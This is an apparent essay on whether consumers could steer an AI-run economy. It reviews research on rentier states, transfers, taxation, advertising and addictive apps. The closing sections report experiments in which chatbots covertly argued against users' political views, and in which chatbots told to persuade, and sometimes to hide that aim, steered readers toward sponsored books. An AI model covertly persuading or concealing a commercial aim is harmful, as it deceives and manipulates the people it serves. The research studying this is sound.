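Political scientists have studied governments in a similar position, mostly in oil-producing countries. These "rentier states" live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. In theory, their rulers can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and favours, and stay in power without giving people much say. Ross (2013) reviewed this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

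Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil, and over too short a period. A country might be both undemocratic and dependent on oil because of something in its history that held back every other industry. They followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on natural resources. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

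Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so data from most of those two centuries could reveal little about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500 of oil per person.

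They attribute this to a change in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms, and could then fund themselves from the proceeds. If oil itself were the problem, it should have held back democracy before the 1970s as well.

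The timing fits the theory well, but other things also changed after 1980. Six of the 11 countries that were already significant producers in 1960 are around the Persian Gulf, so events in that region could explain part of the difference. Andersen and Ross allow for permanent differences between countries, but that doesn't remove the effects of events that affected one region at one time.

Their evidence is also about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Canada and the United States, both among those 11 producers, stayed democratic. An established democracy that came to rely on taxes from AI might stay democratic too, although neither country ever stopped needing its people's taxes.

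### More money for the mayor

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) shows how outside money can weaken voters' control even where elections continue. Brazil's federal government gives each municipality an amount that jumps when its population passes certain thresholds. A town just above a threshold is much like one just below it, except that its mayor has more to spend. The study compared such towns, using random federal audits to measure corruption.

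The study found that a 10% increase in transfers raised the share of mayors involved in corruption, broadly defined, by 4.7 percentage points, and the share involved in severe violations by 7.3 points. It also lowered the share of rival candidates with a college degree by 2.7 points and raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. Services equal the mayor's competence multiplied by whatever money the mayor doesn't take:

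services = competence × (budget − theft)

Suppose the budget is 100 and voters expect the mayor to take 10. If he takes another 9, services fall by a tenth, and he looks a tenth less competent than he is. If the budget is 200 and voters expect him to take 20, taking another 9 cuts services by only a twentieth. A bigger budget therefore lets him steal more before voters turn against him. In line with this, voters in towns just above the thresholds punished mayors less for exposed corruption.

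Some of the extra money did help residents. Brollo and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same transfer system in the 1980s, which found that larger transfers led to more spending on schools and better literacy. People were better off but had less control over their mayors, a position similar to that of comfortable consumers in an AI-run economy.

In Brazil, the money went to town halls, not households. Direct payments would be harder to steal, because people would notice if they didn't arrive. But a government that taxed AI companies would probably spend part of the revenue itself, and voters would have the same trouble judging how well it spent that part.

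### Why taxed people demand more

Governments may answer to taxpayers because taxpayers can refuse to pay. If so, people who pay no tax have lost leverage that they can't easily replace. But the reason may instead be that taxpayers get angrier when officials waste money they regard as their own. In that case, people who receive transfers might come to feel the same way about that money.

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door to register homeowners and ask for a property tax that almost nobody had paid before. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit first. In those neighbourhoods, the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

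People there also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. The average participant spent time and travel money worth about a day's household income to do so.

People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. Participation rose because people were registered as taxpayers, which suggests that they were bargaining. One person at a meeting complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion in the neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best, but notes that it can't explain why people who had already paid came too. The campaign may also have convinced people that the government was capable of more than they had thought.

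The experiment measured whether people spoke up, not whether officials did what they asked. Participation was also uneven, since 75% of those at the meetings were men, according to ICTD, a research centre on taxation. ICTD adds that a property tax is easy to notice, whereas a tax hidden in shop prices may lead to fewer demands. That is a drawback of relying on consumption taxes.

*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin, 2016) tested whether tax matters even when nobody can refuse to pay it. Martin ran a game in Kampala, Uganda, with 296 people playing citizens. In one version, a citizen received 1,000 shillings and paid 500 in tax, which the researchers doubled and gave to a "leader" as a group fund. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the leader's 1,000 came from outside. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000 to divide between the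 two of them. A citizen who disliked the result could pay 100 shillings to make the leader lose 400.

On average, untaxed citizens punished leaders who gave them less than 408 shillings, while taxed citizens punished leaders who gave them less than 460. Citizens never met the same leader twice, so punishing one could not bring them more money later. Martin argues that taxed citizens punished more readily because they were trying to recover a loss, and people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it.

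She sees a similar contrast in Ugandan politics. When almost $20 million of foreign aid vanished from the prime minister's office in 2012, no protests were reported. The same year, nobody was collecting the market's rubbish in the town of Lira. The traders, who paid fees to the council, dumped refuse in front of city hall, and collections quickly resumed.

The effect of tax isn't always this clear. Martin reports that a 2013 study in Indonesia by the political scientist Laura Paler found that taxed people were more willing to pay for information about their government, but no more politically active in general. Tax made people more likely to act against the incumbent only if they were already active and had little information.

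Later experiments in Uganda suggest that people can also feel this way about money they never paid in. In *Owning It* (2020), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues used the same kind of game but told some citizens that the leader's fund came from oil and that half of it was the share "that belongs to you". These citizens demanded about 44 shillings more than others whose fund came from oil. Taxing people raised their demands by almost as much, about 42 shillings. But telling people that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had almost no effect.

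The oil message did not clearly raise people's ratings of how much the fund belonged to them, perhaps because the scale had only four points. A similar message about foreign aid raised both the ratings and the demands. De la Cuesta and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 2,514 Ugandans and found that such messages made heads of household more willing to hold politicians to account.

A government could therefore make people more demanding by describing a payment as their personal share of the country's wealth. It could also do the reverse, as Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, did when he called the country's oil "my oil". But the researchers gave every citizen in these games the power to spend 100 shillings of their own to take 400 from a leader. Feeling like owners doesn't help people who can't punish their leaders, and outside the laboratory, recipients would mostly have to rely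 on their votes to do that.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into an investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, and in that respect its government resembles a rentier state.

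The dividend has proved very hard to abolish. When the government asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, 83% said no. But a fall in oil prices later caused a large budget deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, as it does other spending.

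Alaska's voters have protected the existence of their dividend much better than its value. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would require. They now have to divide the same money between the dividend, schools and other services. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the same as the first one, although US prices had more than tripled in between.

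### Pensioners

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can live on transfers and still have power. Many depend largely on a state pension, and few could go on strike, yet politicians are reluctant to upset them. US law has raised Social Security pensions automatically with prices since 1975. In 2005, just after winning re-election, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of the system into private accounts, but Congress never voted on it.

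Pensioners vote in large numbers. In the 2020 presidential election, 76% of US citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners also believe they have earned the money. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding Social Security from workers' wages partly so that workers would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could scrap the program.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, which Congress can change. But workers' confidence that the money is theirs has protected those benefits, as the experiments in Uganda would suggest.

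People in an AI-run economy would have one advantage over pensioners, because nearly everyone would receive the transfer and have a reason to defend it. But unlike pensioners, they would not have spent decades paying for it. Today's workers also have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old, while the owners of AI companies would not expect to need a basic income.

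The example of pensioners also depends on elections that can remove a government. Where such elections exist, recipients could vote for larger payments with fewer restrictions, which would give their spending more influence over what shops sell. Without them, people would have money only if somebody powerful wanted them to have it.

### Would owners pay to keep their customers?

Some people expect owners to want transfers. In Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, Martin Ford, who writes about automation, says it doesn't matter if machines make everything, but "people have to have money to buy it". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that the need for customers doesn't stop firms from replacing workers, but owners might still support a basic income that restored their sales.

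Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, worked out which owners would want to pay for transfers. In his model, everyone buys one unit of each product in the same order of need, starting with necessities such as bread, until their money runs out. AI has made skilled work worthless, so everyone earns the same low wage. Each product belongs to one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch.

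Suppose each person earns $100, and every product costs $4 to make and sells for $10. People can afford only the first ten products. The owner of the twelfth product sells nothing, so he would like everyone to have another $20. People would then buy 12 products and the owners would make $72 per person before tax, so the government could fund the $20 with a tax of about 28% on all the owners' profits. The twelfth owner would keep $4.33 per customer instead of nothing.

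He would not want a higher tax, because his customers could already afford his product. If he controlled the government, people would receive a basic income, but he would set its size to suit what he sold.

The owner who makes bread would want no tax at all. Everyone buys bread anyway, and the tax would cut his profit from $6 per customer to $4.33. The owners as a group would also lose, keeping $52 per person instead of $60. The $20 they pay in tax comes back to them as sales, but they have to spend $8 of it making the two extra products.

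The outcome therefore depends on how owners influence the government. When owners in Saint-Paul's model compete by offering politicians money, the producers of necessities outbid the rest, and the basic income falls to zero. If public pressure made a generous basic income unavoidable, these producers would rather block AI and keep paying skilled workers. A single dominant owner would usually prefer AI with a basic income, unless the government couldn't collect enough tax to make his product affordable.

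*Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (2025) gives some reason to expect the lobbying version. It finds a strong correlation in Western countries between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and the decline of democracy over the past 25 years. This correlation can't show that the billionaires caused the decline, and it doesn't test Saint-Paul's model.

Saint-Paul's owners also need people to start with some money of their own. In an AI-run economy, wages would be close to zero. If people's only income came from a tax on the profits firms made by selling to them, his equations would give no sales at all, however high the tax. Each round of spending would return less than the last, because production always costs something. The money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a tax on what firms sell to each other, and the firms that paid it might have no interest in keeping people as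 customers.

An owner might still support a basic income out of kindness or fear of unrest. Bélisle-Pipon, in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, points out that much of the recent attention to it has come from technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman rather than the community groups that traditionally campaign on welfare. The leaders' support might help start a basic income, but people would be unwise to rely on it to keep one going.

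### Owning shares instead

Another possibility is to give people part of the AI companies themselves. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose giving everyone an ownership stake to share the wealth from AI when work no longer does so. Altman has moved from supporting a basic income to supporting "collective ownership" of parts of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*.

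Shares let people's income grow with the economy, and they can also give people more legal protection than a transfer. Shareholders can sue a company that pays them less than others who hold the same class of shares, whereas people whose benefits a legislature reduces can usually only complain or vote. A government could still tax the shares heavily or confiscate them, but it would have to do so openly and would frighten other shareholders.

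Much of this protection disappears if the state holds the shares on everyone's behalf. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government, can earn plenty of money without giving people any right to it. Alaska has a very large one, but the legislature still decides the residents' dividend each year. The fund's managers, not the public, would also vote its shares.

People who own shares personally can also lose them by selling. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money or doubted that the vouchers would ever be worth much, and sold them cheaply. A small number of investors ended up controlling many of the most valuable companies. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, but it would have to decide what to do about those who were desperate for cash,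 and a later government could lift the ban.

Shares could also give people a vote on decisions that their purchases don't affect, such as whether AI companies build more powerful AI. To control those decisions, people would need enough voting shares to outvote the founders, and managers, human or AI, who carried out the result.

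## How far did producers shape wants before AI?

Shares or a secure basic income would give people money, but their spending could steer an economy only if producers didn't decide what people wanted. Long before AI, economists argued about how much producers shape people's wants, and later researchers tried to measure it.

### Galbraith's demons

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Other people would be right to make him the shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich countries were like the man in this second case, because their production created the wants it satisfied.

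He described two ways production creates wants. People see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, and firms advertise. He thought advertising worked only on people who were far from physical need, since a hungry man doesn't have to be told he wants food. If so, the comfortable consumers of an AI-run economy would be easy to persuade.

Galbraith's cautious conclusion was that economists can't assume people are better off when an economy produces more. Suppose an advertisement makes a man feel $50 worse about his old coat, and buying a new one makes him feel $50 better. The sale adds to GDP, but he feels no better than he did before the advertisement, and he has paid for a coat. Galbraith's bolder conclusion was that demand for much of what a rich country makes would not exist if producers did not create it, so the last part of the country's output is worth nothing.

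### Hayek's reply

Hayek argued in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature. Hayek learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others, but he thought it absurd to call it unimportant for that reason.

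He also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing a want and determining it. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors, and consumers also copy one another. Producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are therefore only one of many things that shape what people want, and each consumer can choose among the competing offers.

The example of novels refutes Galbraith's bold conclusion, because it shows that a want can be both manufactured and valuable. The cautious conclusion, that a sale can't show by itself that the buyer is better off, still holds because the novel and the coat look the same in the sales figures.

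Hayek's second argument shows that a single firm has limited power while it has competitors. But competitors' efforts don't always cancel out. Two coffee roasters competing over which coffee a shopper buys both encourage the shopper to drink coffee. Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer really could determine what consumers want. He thought producers couldn't do this in the economy he knew, but that depends on facts that could change.

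Whether consumers can steer producers depends less on where their wants came from than on who can change those wants at will. A reader who learned to love Austen at school still directs publishers, because no publisher can get rid of that taste when it becomes inconvenient.

### What a purchase reveals

Economists have modelled advertising as information, as persuasion and as something people consume along with the product. Suppose a shopper would pay $6 for a jar of coffee that costs $8. She sees an advertisement, becomes willing to pay $9, and buys a jar.

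If she had been looking for decaffeinated coffee and learned from the advertisement that this coffee is decaffeinated, the jar was worth $9 to her all along. She gains $1, and the roaster learns from her purchase what she really wants.

If it changed her tastes without giving her any information, this is preference shaping. She gains $1 judged by her new tastes and loses $2 judged by her old ones, and we can't tell from the purchase which tastes should count.

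The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed the third model in 1993. They treated an advertisement as a good that goes with the product, much as milk goes with coffee. The shopper's tastes never change. She has always valued plain coffee at $6 and coffee with glamour at $9, and the advertisement supplies the glamour. Again she gains $1.

However, Becker and Murphy allowed for advertisements that people would rather not see. Suppose this one makes the shopper feel dowdy unless she drinks the coffee, and feeling dowdy is as bad as losing $3. If she buys the jar, she is $2 worse off than before she saw the advertisement. If she doesn't, she is $3 worse off. She is right to buy the coffee, and she would have been better off if nobody had advertised it. In symbols, her wellbeing is U(x, A), where x is the amount of coffee and A the amount of advertising. Advertising makes her want more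 coffee if

∂²U/∂x∂A > 0

and this can be true even when ∂U/∂A, the direct effect of the advertising on her wellbeing, is negative.

In every case the roaster sells one jar for $8 and has the same reason to make another, so researchers need other evidence to tell the cases apart, such as whether people would pay to avoid advertisements. For years, Facebook showed no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. Erik Brynjolfsson and other researchers surveyed about 53,000 people and found that users with and without advertisements placed similar values on Facebook, about $32 a month. The advertisements apparently didn't bother users much. But this doesn't rule out persuasion, because people may not object to an influence they haven't noticed.

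### Television advertising for 288 brands

If advertising had no effect, it would hardly matter which model was right, as Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) point out in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. They measured how television advertising affected 288 well-known American grocery and household brands, using weekly sales from 12,671 shops between 2010 and 2014.

The effect of advertising is hard to measure mainly because firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. Soup makers advertise in winter, so in a simple comparison, sales caused by cold weather would appear to come from the advertisements. Shapiro and colleagues relied on the fact that firms buy most television time months ahead and often in bulk, so the exact week in which a town sees a commercial depends partly on which slots were free. They compared each shop's sales across weeks with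 more and less advertising, after allowing for the season, national trends and prices. Comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets gave almost the same results.

For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, counting purchases over the following year. Doubling advertising would therefore raise sales by about 1%, as much as a price cut of about 0.6% would, based on the median response to prices. For two-thirds of the brands, the effect of advertising was too small to distinguish from zero.

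Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average effect above 0.15, more than ten times as high. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the commercials households saw had found an effect of 0.05 for established products. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured studies with large effects, and that television advertising may have become less effective.

They calculate that the last dollars spent lost money for more than 80% of brands. Only about a third of brands did better with their actual advertising than they would have with none, although the estimates for many brands are too imprecise to tell. Galbraith treated the size of advertising budgets as a sign of advertising's power over consumers, but these results suggest that managers often spent the money without knowing what it did. A manager whose career depends on advertising also has little reason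 to prove that it doesn't work.

The study is strong evidence that established brands gained little from slightly more television advertising. It is weaker evidence about new products, or about what people would want if they had grown up without commercials. It also measures each brand separately, so it can't test whether all advertising together makes people want to buy more.

### Selling to people who would buy anyway

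Online advertisers can choose their audience much more precisely, but some chose people who needed no persuading. eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisements to people who searched for "eBay". *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that in a test without these advertisements, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results.

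They also turned off eBay's advertisements for other searches, such as for a particular kind of guitar, in about 30% of US local markets. The advertisements won some new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on reaching regular customers, whose purchases didn't change, and eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent. This fits the information model best, since the advertisements mainly worked on people who might not have known what eBay sold.

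Small effects are also very hard to detect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer kept half of each sale as profit, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But sales during the campaign averaged $7 per person, and the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

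If N people see the advertisements and another N don't, the standard error of the difference in their average sales is

$75 × √(2/N)

With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 34 cents, almost as large as the effect. An experiment of this size would miss a profitable campaign about three times in four. With a million people in each group, the standard error falls to 11 cents, and the experiment would usually detect an effect. Distinguishing a 15% profit from a 5% loss would typically take hundreds of millions of people, each followed for a week. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for a campaign's return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

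Advertising may have paid for itself even when a study detects no effect. Lewis and Rao also warn against relying on comparisons made without an experiment. Suppose an advertisement has to win one customer for every 6,000 people who see it to break even, and those people were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than people who don't see it. That difference is 600 times the effect the researcher is looking for.

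This is a serious problem for the television study, which was not an experiment. But because firms mostly aim their advertising at likely buyers, any remaining error would probably make television commercials look more effective than they are. The estimated effect for the median brand fell by about half once Shapiro and colleagues controlled for places, seasons and trends.

A more recent experiment by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Winning a customer was expensive even with personal data. The median advertiser spent about $40 for each extra customer, and would have spent roughly a third more without data on what people did on other websites and apps.

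### Brand tastes that last for decades

A lifetime with a brand may strongly affect what people buy, even if one more week of commercials has little effect. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved between states. Migrants find the same brands, prices and commercials as their new neighbours, so any remaining difference in what they buy should come from their past.

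About 60% of the difference disappeared as soon as people moved. The rest took more than 20 years to halve, and some remained after 50 years. Suppose a brand of coffee has 60% of the market in a migrant's old state and 40% in her new one. She would buy it about 48% of the time when she arrived, and still about 44% two decades later.

The study found that past experience mattered more for products that firms advertise heavily. This might mean that advertising builds lasting tastes, or that firms advertise most where customers are loyal. Migrants could also have picked up their tastes from their parents or from what local shops sold. So the study shows that brand tastes last, but not that advertising created them.

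Lasting tastes weaken consumers' influence even when nobody has manipulated those tastes. A new roaster with slightly better coffee may fail because shoppers are used to an established roaster's coffee, and the established roaster then has less reason to improve. Still, preferring one coffee to another matters much less than wanting something one would rather not want.

### Apps people would rather use less

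In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied how much of people's social media use they would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, its members still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

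Another randomly chosen group was able to set daily time limits on their own phones. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% still had limits that restricted them at the end of the experiment, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep this feature for three weeks, although a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it.

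Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model and estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than the 22 minutes because each extra minute today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers whom the surveys encouraged to set limits.

People can overuse something and still value it highly. *Digital addiction* (2026), an update by the same researchers, puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for American social media users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives those users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Most participants felt their smartphones made their lives better, although 19% felt the opposite.

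The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the companies caused, but in March 2026 a US court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the old estimate may be too low for today's apps.

Apart from problems of self-control, people can also draw each other into using a product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram.

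The second answers suggest that the average student would be better off if TikTok didn't exist, even though the first answers, taken alone, imply that it was worth $59 a month to each student. Like the dowdy coffee drinker, the students would find it unpleasant to go without the product, but because of other users rather than an advertisement. They were guessing about a month in which their friends weren't on the app either, which none of them had experienced. If they guessed correctly, a platform can keep growing because each user gives the next one a reason to join, even when most would prefer that it didn't exist.

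### The price of persuasion

In the cases that have been measured, producers had little power to create whatever wants they chose. They could nudge shoppers between established brands, and had more influence when a product was new to people, when it was habit-forming, or when people found it hard to leave because their friends used it. Hayek was therefore closer to the truth about advertising, but social media supports Galbraith's view better than any example he had in 1958.

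Advertising's influence was limited partly by its cost. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that, for the median brand whose commercials had any positive effect, a week's advertising would have had to be more than five times as effective to pay for itself. It would also have paid for itself at about a fifth of the cost. A coffee company, for example, had to pay for each showing, play the same 30-second commercial to everyone watching, and guess afterwards whether it had sold more coffee.

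## How much can AI systems change what people want and buy?

A chatbot avoids most of the limits of the coffee company's commercial. It can talk to each customer separately for very little money, answer objections, and record whether the conversation ended in a sale. Conversation itself also seems to help persuade people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), talking with an AI adviser persuaded people more than a fixed hint or a conversation with another person did.

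### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a woman who usually buys Brazilian coffee asks an AI assistant what to buy. The assistant might change her choice, so that she tries a Kenyan coffee this week although her tastes haven't changed. It might change a belief, by telling her, truly or falsely, that the Kenyan coffee is fresher. It might change a preference, so that she craves a coffee she didn't want before, without learning anything about it. Or it might change how she forms preferences, for example if she stops trying things for herself and comes to want whatever the assistant suggests.

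Changing one of a consumer's choices may affect only one sale, but an AI assistant that changed how she forms preferences could affect everything she buys for years. Whoever ran the assistant could then steer production through her spending. Nearly all the evidence is about choices and about opinions on policy. Opinions mix beliefs with preferences, since people may come to support a policy because they have learned a fact or because they now care about different things.

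### More persuasive than debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

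The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control conversation, AI moved people's ratings by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7.

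Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

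The remaining experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to donate to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years competed with an AI system to persuade them. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. People also give away part of a small bonus much more easily than they give up money meant for rent.

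The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had discussed the charity received a new £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time, so there is no evidence that the AI made anyone lastingly more generous, though it had changed their earlier choice.

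### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, starting four weeks before the experiment. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that, for eight weeks, argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

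The single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments moved it by 1 point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect an effect of the covert arguments, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues chose it because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to mention it. Even so, 40% of the group never heard about it, and those who did usually heard little. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

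The timing also differed, because the researchers asked for people's opinions immediately after the open conversation. The covert effect was almost three times its average size among people who had an opening for the topic in the previous day. That suggests the effect fades, although the researchers did not assign those openings at random. The contrast between 1 and 21 points is therefore weak evidence about the effect of secrecy itself, because it compares a few passing remarks over two months with a sustained argument that ended moments before the survey.

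Shoppers have less of this protection. Someone who asks which coffee machine to buy has raised the subject herself, and she may buy one before any effect fades. But a chatbot that tried to sell coffee machines to people who had never thought of owning one would have to keep mentioning them, and users might notice. Even the restrained chatbot in this experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

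A smaller test in the same study was closer to selling a product. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or presented social media more positively. The positive version improved attitudes toward social media about half as much as the open conversation changed views on basic income. About 60% of this effect remained three weeks later. The test did not measure how much people used social media.

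### A chatbot that sells books

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) found that a GPT-4-based assistant could influence which product people chose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this in a more realistic shop, where 2,012 American e-book readers each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

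The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They also asked readers which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of each reader's answers that were right, with readers who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
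|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The models then praised the sponsored books, tailoring the praise to each reader, and either attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Disparaging the other books predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored ones did. However, the models picked their own tactics, so this doesn't prove which ones worked.

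Out of 1,000 readers, about 224 would pick a sponsored book on the search page and about 612 after talking to the persuasive chatbot. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the extra demand was not due to the books' quality or to what readers had wanted. A publisher who saw those sales would still have good reason to commission more books of the same kind. Production would then be following readers' purchases, even though sponsors had largely guided what readers bought.

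After choosing a book, readers could swap it for $1. Only 30–39% of readers in each group kept their book, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have created real conviction, because readers would otherwise have been more likely to give up the books it had talked them into. But few readers in any group can have wanted their book very much, since most took the dollar instead and the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

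The swap suggests that the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them want a book more. When the researchers revealed the promotion and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The experiment covered one choice of a free book. Someone spending her own money on a refrigerator might compare the alternatives more carefully. But a real advertiser could promote products that suited each shopper, which might work better than promoting books at random.

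### Labels and warnings

The warning and labels in the bookshop reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. A different kind of disclosure had more success in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Without any disclosure, the chatbot moved support for the policy by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

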